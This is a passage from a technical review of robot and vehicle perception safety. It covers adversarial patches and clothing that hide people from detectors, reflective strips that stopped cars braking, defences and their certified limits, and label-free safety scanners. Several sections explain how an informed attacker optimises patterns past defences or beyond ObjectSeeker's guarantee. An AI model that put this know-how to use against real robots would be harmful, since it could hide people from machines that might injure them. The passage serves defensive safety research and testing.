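| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Mazda results are the strongest evidence that the strips themselves caused a problem. Under the brightest street lighting, the car lost 84% of its speed when the mannequin wore plain black and none when it wore black with strips. The Honda did not slow for any of the clothing on an unlit road, so those results are less informative. With 20 lux of street lighting, it slowed by 39% for black clothing but not at all for the strips or the reflective jacket.

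Kidd and Spivey did not run statistical tests because the sample was small and the cars differed so much. Each car made at most 18 runs with the strips. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why two cars never slowed in those runs when both had slowed for the same black clothes without strips.

The cause of the failures is less certain because the researchers recorded the cars' speed and dashboard warnings, but not the detectors' output. The result would have been the same whether a car missed the mannequin, labelled it as something else, or recognised it but did not brake. The researchers suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a complete human shape.

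The strips do not defeat every system. The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, in which the mannequin wore the strips under 10 lux of lighting, and it still slowed by 82%. The Honda CR-V failed even though IIHS had given it an "advanced" rating for pedestrian protection at night, based on tests with mannequins in black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed specifications for mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design systems that work well for those mannequins and poorly for people dressed differently.

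Road workers usually wear strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which Kidd and Spivey did not test. The US motoring association AAA tested clothing closer to this in its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). It used a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3, from the 2024 and 2025 model years, at the same speed of 25 mph. The mannequin wore either ordinary clothes or a full high-visibility outfit that met a US safety standard.

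In daylight, the high-visibility clothing caused no problems, and the cars avoided the mannequin in 95% of runs. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. In AAA's night tests, the share of collisions avoided rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025, but some newer cars can still fail to respond to people wearing high-visibility clothing.

Nobody designed these clothes to fool a detector, so the results are weak evidence of how well an optimised pattern would work. But the clothing changed whether a real car braked, whereas most experiments on adversarial clothing measured only a model's output. An attacker would also struggle to get a victim to wear an adversarial pattern, though many workers already have to wear reflective clothing.

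The IIHS and AAA tests involved only cars, and it is unclear whether the problem extends to robots. Reflective strips return light towards its source, so a robot with a lamp beside its camera might see a similar pattern of bright segments. However, a slow robot would have more time than a car to detect the rest of the person's body.

### The robot that reportedly mistook a man for a box

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot moved boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. The man, who was in his forties, worked for a robotics company and had come to check whether the robot's sensor was working. The robot grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

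The first reports of the South Korean worker's death presented it as a recognition error. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes. 1News' *Man crushed to death by industrial robot in South Korea* (2023) attributed a similar account to the police. Asia Business Daily made the claim in its headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

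The police gave a different account two days after the death. In an Associated Press report carried by The Star, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local station said that the robot was not an advanced, AI-powered machine. A second, unnamed officer said that its sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security video indicated that the man had approached the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered it. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the officer added that this was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

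These statements were early, and police were still investigating whether the machine was defective or unsafe. But the second account fits the known facts better than the first. If the sensor responded to the box in the man's hands, it identified the box correctly. The robot had no apparent means of recognising that a person was holding the box.

Like the packing robot, the card-picking arm described earlier could not recognise people. Jia and colleagues used a patch to make the arm aim at a hand, whereas the packing robot apparently caused the Goseong death without being deceived. The death is evidence that a machine can be dangerous if it cannot recognise people, but it does not show whether an attacker could cause a failure in a machine that can.

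### Workplace injuries without any sign of recognition

The Associated Press report mentions two more accidents in South Korea, which involved even simpler machines or events. In March 2023, a manufacturing robot seriously injured a worker who was examining it at a car-parts factory in Gunsan. The year before, a robot beside a conveyor belt killed a worker at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek.

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* summarises a government record of an accident in the United States in June 2021. A man was working on an automated guided vehicle, a driverless transporter, when a second one approached and hit him with its forks. He was taken to hospital with a broken leg. The record has no information on whether the second vehicle had a sensor that should have stopped it.

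A similar accident happened in Japan in June 2025. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況* (2026), a list of fatal workplace accidents, describes a temporary worker operating welding equipment who leaned in between a transfer robot and the parts fixture to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker, who died in January 2026.

None of these four accounts mentions software that recognised people, and in Goseong the police rejected the idea of a recognition error. In at least four of the five accidents, the victim was checking, operating or repairing equipment. That work may take a person where the machine's designers expected nobody to be while it was moving.

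Five accidents cannot show what share of robot injuries involve no recognition of people. Short injury reports often leave out which sensors a machine had and whether they were switched on. A reliable count would need this information for every case, and the machine's log where one exists.

Older injury statistics would also be a poor guide to newer robots. According to Asia Business Daily, about 95% of robot injuries occur in manufacturing, where many robots are fixed arms. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) distinguish traditional industrial robots, which are caged off from workers, from newer ones designed to share workers' space. A robot that depends on recognising people can fail in ways that a caged arm cannot. As more such robots enter workplaces, recognition errors could cause a larger share of injuries even if the total falls.

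### Crash rates and signs of deliberate attacks

Cruise described the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its driverless cars in more than five million miles. One injury is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If injuries occurred independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

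This figure is also three years old. Cruise suspended its driverless operations in October 2023, so the rate does not describe the software or fleets on the road in 2026. It counts injuries whatever their cause, and in the only case it includes, a human driver caused the first collision. The rate of injuries caused by recognition errors alone could be much lower.

Uber's records from before the Tempe crash suggest that few crashes have anything to do with recognising people. Its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two: a bent bollard in one, and a parked car in the other after the operator had taken over. In the remaining two, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary test car. The NTSB's summary does not give the distance driven, so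 a crash rate cannot be calculated.

A low accident rate would not mean that attacks are unlikely to succeed, because an attacker can choose the place and wait for the right moment, while an ordinary failure needs a person, a difficult view and a fast-moving machine to coincide by chance. The accident rate is more useful for investigating an injury, because it indicates how plausible an ordinary failure is as an explanation.

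Investigators did not attribute any of the accidents described here to deliberate manipulation of a machine's perception. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the fatal trip, and Exponent found no hardware or software faults in the Cruise car. These findings are limited evidence against an attack, because an attack might not leave an obvious fault; a camera looking at an adversarial patch would still be working normally.

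To tell an attack from an ordinary error, investigators would need the original sensor data as well as the labels. They could look for an unusual pattern in the camera images, or for a group of lidar points that disappeared while the camera still showed a person. The data from the Uber and Cruise cars was detailed enough to trace errors within fractions of a second. The published record of the 2021 transporter accident contains only a short description of the injury, which would be the same whether or not someone had interfered with the vehicle.

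## Hardening perception and testing its robustness

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed how its software used detections. Most defences against deliberate attacks work at an earlier stage, by retraining the detector or cleaning up the image first. These defences usually reduce accuracy on ordinary images by a small, easily measured amount. It is harder to judge how well they protect against attacks, since a defence can score well only because nobody has designed an attack against it.

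### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with the correct labels, to the detector's training data. The developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the error low even under the worst perturbation allowed:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step attacks the current version of the detector $f_\theta$, and the outer step trains it to give the right answer $y$ anyway.

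*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to patches and clothing. It places a square patch at random inside about half of the labelled boxes in each training image, divides the patch into 64 smaller squares, and keeps the half that most affect the detector's error. It then adds a faint perturbation across the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. It uses each gradient calculation for both the attack and the training update, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary training.

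On unaltered pedestrian photographs, PBCAT lowered the average precision of a Faster R-CNN detector from 96.2% to 95.4%. When the attacker knew the defence, PBCAT raised average precision from 37.3% to 77.6% against a patch like the 2019 cardboard one, and from almost zero to 60.2% and 56.4% against two kinds of adversarial clothing.

The faint perturbation was essential. Training on square patches alone left average precision at 35.4% against the patch and below 2% against the clothing, about the same as with no defence.

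The benefit also varied with the detector. On FCOS, which has a different design, PBCAT scored 58.0% against the patch. That is only 4.1 points better than the undefended detector, but 28.1 points better than an earlier form of adversarial training, which had made FCOS worse. Li and colleagues did not test any YOLO detectors, which most of the attacks on people described above targeted.

Almost all of these tests were digital. The physical test used four videos supplied by the teams that designed the clothing, whose patterns were presumably not optimised against PBCAT. The defended detector found the wearers in most frames, but the paper does not report how many, or how long the gaps in detection lasted.

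### Finding the patch

A second approach trains the detector to recognize the patch. In *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) built Ad_YOLO+ by adding an "adversarial patch" class to a YOLOv5 detector. For training, they pasted patches over detected objects, scaling each patch to 30% of the object's box, and mixed these images with ordinary photographs. The detector detects both the patch and the object behind it, without altering the image.

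In a simulator test of Ad_YOLO+, a vehicle followed a target while software pasted a patch onto the target in every camera frame. Ad_YOLO+ detected the target with an average precision of 71.44%, compared with 8.76% for an undefended detector. The undefended detector was a small version of YOLOv5, whereas Ad_YOLO+ uses the largest, so model size may explain some of the gap. The targets were cars, and no people were involved. On ordinary images, Ad_YOLO+ had an accuracy of 85.4%, 2.61 points higher than the older Ad_YOLO, and it processed 18 frames per second.

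Gu and colleagues use two terms that overstate what their tests showed. They call their attack "adaptive" because the patch moves and changes size with the target, but they did not optimise it against Ad_YOLO+. They also report a "provable" accuracy of 74.63% without describing a procedure that would prove anything about an individual image. They acknowledge in their limitations section that Ad_YOLO+ failed to detect patches made from other image collections.

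Other defences find the patch and then erase or repaint it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences of various kinds on person detection, using 94 types of patch. Without a defence, average precision across eleven detectors was 30.7%. The best three defences raised it to about 76%, but ran at very different speeds. NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 11 cm. PAD took about 30 seconds, in which the same robot would cover 45 m.

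More dangerously, in photographs of printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and removed those people from the image, so the defence itself could hide a person from the robot. In the same physical tests, the defences did worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera, as it would be on someone walking towards a robot.

The defences had more trouble finding patches that look like ordinary pictures. NAPGuard, one of the best three, raised average precision against one such design from 71.2% to only 74.0%. These patches were also weaker attacks, since undefended detectors scored about 34% against the 2019 patch. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of similar examples in the defences' training data. Retraining three defences on a wider range of patches improved them by about 15 points on average. *DisPatch* (2025) instead uses an image generator to replace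 patches with harmless content.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows about a patch finder can optimise the pattern $p$ to get past it while still hiding the person:

$$\min_{p}\; L_{\text{hide}}(p) + \lambda\, L_{\text{defence}}(p)$$

The second term falls as the defence becomes less likely to react, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For example, the LGS defence smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, so an attacker who knows this can make the pattern smooth from the start.

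Together, the results of Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues show how much an attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter. Both teams tested the defences below with Faster R-CNN. The first column of results gives the average over many patches made without regard to the defence, and the other two give results for attackers who knew the defence. The image sets and attacks differ, so only large differences between columns mean much.

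| Defence | Unaware attacker, patches | Informed attacker, patch | Informed attacker, clothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% | 0.2% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% | 2.3% |
| Ad_YOLO | 72.8% | 39.0% | 0.5% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% | 3.9% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% | 2.2% |
| PBCAT | Not tested | 77.6% | 60.2% |

NAPGuard leads the first column but falls well behind Jedi in the second. LGS does worse against an informed attacker than no defence. Jedi, which detects areas of unusually high disorder, loses little performance against such an attacker. Zheng and colleagues plausibly explain this by noting that a pattern without that disorder is also a weaker attack. Every defence except PBCAT fails almost completely against adversarial clothing.

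Two teams can both claim to have tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it and still reach different conclusions, depending on how hard each tried to break it. Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass, while Li and colleagues call it the best defence that does not use adversarial training, although Jedi ranks first among such defences in their own table.

PAD stayed relatively robust in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, who attribute this to the difficulty of calculating gradients through its large segmentation model. This protection is limited because the tests show only that one way of searching for an adversarial pattern failed, and a better search may find one later. Attackers can often replace a step that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation and optimise through that.

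Keeping the defence secret is a poor substitute for testing it this way. The defender has to settle on a version and release it first. An attacker can then buy the same robot, copy its software or download the public model it uses, and work on the attack for months.

Randomness makes attacks harder without relying on secrecy. *AdROD* (2026) defends driving systems with a randomised group of detectors. Such a system could also make long runs of misses less likely. Suppose a pattern fools 80% of the detectors in a large group. A robot that picked one detector at random and used it throughout an encounter would have an 80% chance of picking a vulnerable one. If it picked a new one for every frame, the chance of thirty misses in a row would be $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.1%. An attacker would then look for a pattern that fools the whole group, so the benefit depends on how different the detectors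 are.

### What ObjectSeeker's certificate guarantees

A certified defence replaces the search for attacks with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does this by masking parts of the image. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced. Each line divides the image in two, and an ordinary detector runs on each side with the other blacked out. This produces 120 masked images, in addition to the original.

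A small patch lies entirely on one side of most lines, so some of the masked images contain no trace of it. In those images, the detector can often recognise a person from the part that remains visible. The software then discards any box from a masked image that mostly overlaps a box of the same class in the original. It merges the remaining boxes and adds them to the output, so a person hidden by the patch in the original image can still be detected.

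To certify an object, a separate program tries every possible patch position. For each one, it needs at least one masked image that removes the whole patch and still yields a good enough box $b_m$ for the true object $b$:

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|} > T$$

Here $|b|$ is the area of a box, $|b_m \setminus b|$ is the area of the detected box that lies outside the object, and $\tau$ is 0.6. In the main results, $T$ is zero, so the condition holds if more than 40% of the detected box lies on the object.

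Passing this test guarantees that the output will contain a correctly labelled box that overlaps the object, whatever the patch shows and however much the attacker knows. The guarantee therefore covers attacks that relabel the object as well as those that hide it, although the output may also contain a false box. It does not cover the object's position, because with $T$ at zero any overlap counts, even a box around only a person's foot.

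The main results apply to a single square patch covering 1% of the image, and only to the objects that passed, in photographs for which the program already had the right answer. The table shows the share of objects that passed for two detectors and two standard image collections. The collections contain 20 and 80 object classes, and the paper does not give a separate figure for people in these results.

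| Patch position | VOC, YOLOR | VOC, Swin | COCO, YOLOR | COCO, Swin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Near the object | 46.7% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| Touching or covering part of the object | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

The last row matters most for a patch that someone wears or holds. At best, fewer than a quarter of objects had a guarantee against such a patch. The others might still withstand a real attack, but there is no proof that they would.

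The physical size of patch that the 1% limit covers also depends on distance. For a camera with a 90° horizontal field of view and an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 1% of the image is a square 144 pixels wide. A 40 cm patch, the size of the 2019 cardboard patch, fills that square at about 2.7 m and covers about 4% of the image at 1.3 m. A robot could therefore start approaching someone with a valid certificate that stops applying over the last few metres, when the robot has the least time to react. The method does not work at any distance against patterned clothing that covers most of the body, because a mask that removes the pattern also removes most of the person.

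A second patch also weakens the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches of 0.5% each on 200 images, checking only a small sample of the possible positions. The share of objects that passed fell to 5.1% when the patches could touch the object.

The defence lowers ordinary accuracy by about one point of average precision, for example from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC. The added computation is a bigger drawback, since the detector must run 121 times per frame. Reaching 25 frames per second took eight graphics processors and other optimisations, which is impractical for most small robots. *ARES* (2025) reports up to 8.9 times as many frames per second by switching robust detection on only when needed. If that switch depends on noticing an attack, an informed attacker would try to avoid triggering it.

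### A pattern across the whole scene

*Adversarial Background*, a 2025 conference poster by Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, challenged the assumption that the adversarial pattern is small by spreading a texture across the entire scene. In simulation, the texture reduced the share of people that YOLOv5s detected by 43 percentage points without a defence and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker running, so the defence prevented only about a fifth of the loss.

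This shows how little protection remains once an attacker exceeds the certificate's stated limits. The certificate is still valid because it never covered such a pattern, whose texture remains on one half of the image when the other half is blacked out.

In a physical test, the attack, shown on a 70-inch monitor, prevented detection in 70% of video frames. It is unclear from the summary whether ObjectSeeker was running in that test. An attack on the background would not require the victim to wear or hold anything, but the attacker would have to control much of what the robot's camera records behind the person. That is easier in front of a large display than in an ordinary corridor.

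### Consistency over time

All eleven defences that Zheng and colleagues compared work on one image at a time. A robot receives a sequence of images, so its software can also check each new frame against the previous ones for implausible changes, such as a person vanishing from the middle of an empty floor, turning into a box or jumping sideways.

In a basic check, the tracker predicts where each known person should be in the next frame, and the software compares that prediction with the new detections. If the person is missing, has a new label or has moved impossibly far, the software keeps the earlier record and makes the robot more cautious until the conflict is resolved. In Huang and colleagues' tests of adversarial clothing, the longest gap in tracking grew from 10 frames to 74 with DeepSORT but stayed at 13 with QDTrack.

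The longer a person goes undetected, the larger the area where they could be. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s could be anywhere within 1.4 m after one second and within about 4 m after DeepSORT's 74 frames, which last almost three seconds at 25 frames per second. A robot that allowed for all those positions would have to stop in most rooms. If it dropped the person's track sooner, it might drive into them.

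Checks on position have a similar gap. At 30 frames per second, a shift of 0.6 m between frames implies a speed of 18 m/s, which software can safely reject for a pedestrian. An informed attacker could instead shift the reported position by 5 cm per frame, which matches an ordinary walking speed of 1.5 m/s and adds up to the same 0.6 m in 0.4 seconds.

Checks of this kind don't help if the robot never detects the person. Zhou and colleagues' outfit hid its wearer in every frame of 19 of 48 videos, so a tracker would have had no earlier detection to rely on. The checks also preserve early mistakes. Uber's car never labelled the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian. A rule that kept the first label would have continued to treat her as a vehicle, although keeping her earlier positions would have helped.

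### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can provide evidence that the first has missed, but the benefit depends on what the software does when they disagree. Suppose an attack makes a camera detector miss a person in 80% of frames, while a lidar detector misses them in 5%, and the errors are independent. Software that requires both sensors to agree misses the person in

$$1 - (0.20 \times 0.95) = 81\%$$

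of frames, slightly more than the attacked camera alone. Software that accepts a detection from either sensor misses them in $0.80 \times 0.05 = 4\%$.

Developers like to require agreement between sensors because it reduces false alarms. If each sensor gives a false alarm in 2% of frames, then by the same arithmetic, requiring both reduces the rate to 0.04%, while accepting either raises it to about 4%, which is more than one false alarm per second at 30 frames per second. To accept either sensor, the software would have to wait for several consistent frames before braking, which loses some of the added safety margin.

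Autoware's camera-lidar model, described above, used the strict rule. A more careful design would slow the robot down when the sensors disagree. If lidar shows something solid in the robot's path and the camera has no label for it, the software can treat it as a possible person, as Cruise's software did with unclassified obstacles.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the sensors fail independently. Two cameras facing the same adversarial shirt may fail together, and a depth estimate computed from the camera image does not add an independent sensor. An attacker who can disturb both sensors also defeats the more permissive rule, which accepts a detection from either one. If each sensor independently misses the person in 80% of frames, this rule still misses them in 64%.

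### Recognising the person but not the collision

A robot can identify everyone correctly and still misjudge whether it is about to hit them. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested this without an attacker in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*. Their benchmark, TouchSafeBench, contains 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot follows a walking person or works beside one. A vision-language model receives images from three moments and decides whether the robot is safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In a second task, it must warn of a collision before it happens.

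The team tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in May 2026. Newer models have since appeared and may do better. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed events against false alarms and averages the result over the three answers.

| | Current state | Early warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best model result | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Human expert, all camera views | 74.1% | 75.3% |

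The models recognised a collision with a person in only 39% of the clips that showed one, averaged across models and input types. They also raised many false alarms. Given colour images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 77.3% of near misses. A robot that stopped for every false alarm would be difficult to work beside.

Wang and colleagues found that the models often described the scene correctly but failed to relate it to the robot's own body. This error was more common than missing or mislabeling objects. In one example, a wall filled the view of the robot's gripper camera during a collision. The model reasoned that the robot's body was behind the camera and answered that there was no contact. When the robot was about to hit furniture or a wall, about half of the wrong answers attributed the impending collision to the nearby person instead.

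Real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people gave a similar result. Nobody was touched in these recordings, so the task was to recognise when someone came within 1 m. GPT-5.5 was right in 52% of clips, about the same as guessing. Its answers almost always followed from its estimates of distance and movement, but those estimates correlated only weakly with measured positions ($r = 0.24$). The error resembles the effect of a mislocation attack, although no attacker was involved, and none of the patch defences above would correct it.

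### How a high score can hide a dangerous miss

Researchers report average precision for many of the defences above. To calculate it, they sort all reported boxes by confidence, so the order of the frames does not affect the score. They then average precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) over every level of recall (the share of real people found).

Suppose a test contains 10,000 appearances of people in video recorded at 30 frames per second. A detector finds 9,910 of them and reports no false boxes. Its precision is 100% up to a recall of 99.1%, after which it finds nobody else, so

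$$\text{AP} = 1.00 \times 0.991 + 0 \times 0.009 = 99.1\%$$

Average precision is 99.1% whether the 90 misses are scattered over the recordings or consecutive. A tracker can bridge nearly all of the scattered misses. But if they are 90 consecutive frames of one person walking towards the robot, the detector misses that person for three seconds, in which the robot travels 4.5 m at 1.5 m/s.

How many frames in a row a detector can safely miss a person depends on the robot. The same robot, which reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s², needs about 0.71 m to stop. A person walking straight towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.19 m while it stops. If they start 5 m apart, 3.1 m remains before braking has to begin. They close that distance at 2.9 m/s, so the robot can miss the person for about 1.07 seconds, or 32 frames, and still stop in time. DeepSORT's ordinary gap of about 0.4 seconds would fit within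 that limit, but its gap of almost three seconds under attack would not.

### What a useful test would report

Such a test needs the complete robot, a mannequin or a suitably protected person, and repeated closed-loop approaches. The most informative results would be:

| Measure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Missed detections | By distance, posture and viewing angle, with ordinary clothing for comparison |
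| Longest run of misses | In seconds, with the distance at which it began |
| Person-to-object labels | How often they occur, which label appears and how long it lasts |
| Position error | The largest overestimate of the person's distance |
| Minimum separation | The smallest gap between robot and person in each run |
| Contact speed | The robot's speed at the moment of contact, for every run that ends in one |
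| Unnecessary stops | The number per hour of normal work |

The first four rows help explain a failure, while minimum separation and contact speed show whether it was dangerous. Unnecessary stops show how much a cautious defence interrupts the robot's work. In some of the mannequin runs, testers should also switch off any backup stop triggered by certified sensors, because otherwise a good result may not reflect the detector's performance.

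Tests need to score task completion separately from safety. About 71% of successful attempts under the default instructions broke a safety condition in *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark whose described tasks involve objects and no people.

The number of trials limits what a result with no failures can prove. If a robot completes 300 independent approaches without a dangerous series of missed detections, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the conditions tested. An attacker who finds one distance and posture at which the defence fails will use them every time, so test reports should give the failure rate for the worst combination as well as the average.

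## Safety functions that do not depend on recognising a person

The backup stop that testers would sometimes need to switch off usually comes from a sensor that does not classify what it detects. Factories protected people this way long before robots used learned vision models. A safety-rated scanner, light curtain or contact sensor stops the machine for anything in its zone, so misclassifying a person does not prevent the stop. But many robots cannot do their work with such a zone active all the time, and engineers disagree about whether a learned model should ever replace these sensors.

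### How a stop works without a label

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane and measures the distance $r(\theta)$ to the nearest surface at each angle $\theta$. An engineer has drawn a protective field in advance, with its edge at distance $R(\theta)$. The scanner signals a stop if

$$r(\theta) < R(\theta) \quad \text{for any angle } \theta$$

usually after the intrusion has lasted for two or more sweeps. The rule contains no class and no confidence score.

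A light curtain applies a similar rule to a row of beams across an opening. According to Thumm and colleagues, industrial sites usually implement speed and separation monitoring by surrounding the robot's workspace with light curtains. A contact sensor, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, reacts only after touching something, so it suits slow machines. A vehicle that reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s² travels 5 cm after touching someone at 0.3 m/s, which a soft bumper can absorb, but 71 cm after touching someone at 1.5 m/s.

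These sensors are also designed to stop the machine when they fail. A safety scanner keeps two output signals switched on while its field is clear. A cut cable, a dead power supply or a failed self-test switches off at least one of them, and the machine stops. The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), requires moving parts to stop or stay still if a component of a protective device fails or is missing. An ordinary camera detector has no equivalent safeguard for a missed person, because its output is the same as for an empty floor.

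Engineers rate the reliability of a safety function by its performance level. Level d, which is common for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

When a robot also has a scanner of this kind, most of the attacks described earlier no longer affect safety. In the last section's example, the mobile robot and the person walking towards it together cover about 1.9 m while the robot stops. A protective field of that length would therefore stop the robot just before contact, even if a patterned shirt had hidden the person, a backdoor had relabelled them or a written sign had prompted the robot to proceed.

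The protection is independent only if the learned software cannot change the protective field. Many vehicles use a longer field at higher speeds and a shorter one at lower speeds. If the navigation software chose the field, an error could leave the vehicle with a short field at high speed. The choice has to depend on a safety-rated speed measurement.

This method is mostly unsuitable for road vehicles because they need too much distance to stop. The car in Tempe needed about 42 m, and the protective fields of safety scanners usually extend only a few metres.

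### Work that requires getting close

A driverless truck has to drive up to the pallet it collects, but its scanner would detect the pallet as an intrusion. The truck therefore mutes part of the scanner's field, temporarily ignoring anything there. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, generally limits speed to 0.3 m/s while person detection is muted.

That speed gives someone time to step aside, but the contact would not be gentle. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion article published by EHS Today, uses the example of a 3,000-pound (1,360 kg) vehicle. At 0.3 m/s, such a vehicle has about 61 J of kinetic energy, while Thumm and colleagues allow 1.6 J for contact with the chest. It would have to slow to 5 cm/s to meet that limit, and even then its motors could keep pushing against someone trapped at a wall.

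Muting can also make protection depend on the camera's label again. If a fixed marker and a separate sensor confirm that the truck has reached the loading point, the camera's output doesn't matter. But if recognising a pallet mutes the field, making a person look like a pallet to the camera would switch off the protection. The Machinery Regulation covers a related case, in which an operator selects a mode that disables a protective device. In that mode, the machine must operate only under reduced-risk conditions, and nobody may be able to trigger a hazardous movement by acting on its sensors, deliberately or accidentally.

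Some tasks cannot be done with a protective field around the robot. A field around Jia and colleagues' card-picking arm would have stopped the arm before it reached the hand, but it would also have prevented every handover. The remaining protection was the arm's built-in limits on power and force.

Power and force limiting does not need labels either, but a robot working without them has to move more slowly. Thumm and colleagues report that people can safely tolerate up to 20 times more force when the body part is free to move than when the robot has trapped it. A robot that cannot tell these cases apart must move slowly enough to be safe if every contact traps someone, and if it hits the most sensitive body part within reach.

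Simple speed caps can also be too permissive. According to Thumm and colleagues, the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2 treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, their test arm would slightly exceed their energy limit for the face. Heavier arms exceed the limits by more, and the rule covers only blunt shapes. Stopping the arm when it detects contact does little to reduce the first peak of force, because the arm reacts too late.

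### Arms above the scanner and robots that fall

A scanner on a mobile robot usually looks along a plane near the floor, where it detects ankles. Someone leaning over a table can have their feet outside the field and their head within reach of the robot's arm. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective sensors, allowed for this by adding a distance that depends on the height $H$ of the scanning plane, in millimetres:

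$$C = 1200 - 0.4H, \qquad C \geq 850$$

For a plane 200 mm above the floor, $C$ is 1.12 m. In the robot arm example, replacing the 0.2 m for intrusion and position errors with this value would increase the separation distance from 1.3 m to about 2.2 m. Few aisles have that much space on both sides of a robot, which is one reason for the interest in sensors that monitor a volume instead of a plane.

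Stopping is not always safe for a legged robot. A wheeled robot that loses power stays where it is, but EHS Today points out that a two-legged robot falls where it stands, and that some weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kg). A robot of that weight with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases about 600 J as it falls. If it is 1.7 m tall and topples without bending, its head lands 1.7 m from its feet, so a protective field that allows only for braking would be too short.

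The robot could instead keep its motors on and stand still after a stop signal. The Machinery Regulation allows stops that leave the power on, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. Balance then becomes part of the safety function, and the software that keeps the robot upright has to be as reliable as the scanner that triggers the stop. The robot would still fall when its battery ran out unless it could sit or kneel first. Under the regulation, a power failure must also not create a hazardous situation or make any moving part fall. A walking robot can hardly meet that requirement literally, but the regulation allows for the possibility that the state of the art may make some objectives unreachable, and then calls for designers to come as close as they can.

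A protective field also doesn't protect against hazards that don't involve contact. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. According to EHS Today, more than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The article uses the incident to argue for the risk assessment that the US standard ANSI R15.08 Part 2 requires warehouse operators to carry out at each site before installing robots.

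### Could an attacker deceive the protective sensor?

The laser attack by Cao and colleagues relied on the driving software ignoring false echoes very close to the lidar. A safety scanner is also a lidar, but it should treat an echo inside its field as an intrusion, so the same attack should stop the robot. This is a prediction from the scanner's design, and the result would depend on how the scanner handles echoes within the first few centimetres.

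Attacks that make a surface appear farther away, or make its echo disappear, would be more dangerous. *Seeing is Deceiving* showed that mirrors can do this to ordinary lidar without any electronics. Certification tests cover dark clothing, dust, sunlight and interference from other scanners, but these conditions occur by chance. None of the attack studies in earlier sections used a certified safety scanner, so they don't show how hard one is to deceive.

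An attacker would still have a harder job than with a camera model, because they would have to affect the physical measurement at the right angles for the whole approach, and a partial failure would usually stop the machine.

The performance level is a poor measure of this risk because it describes how often the equipment fails by itself, and an attack may leave every part working. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026) makes the same distinction between functional safety, which deals with failures and unexpected conditions, and cybersecurity, which also covers deliberate manipulation. The distinction is sound, although the security company VicOne paid for the article, which promotes VicOne's software for testing robots against manipulated images.

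### Should a learned model carry a safety function?

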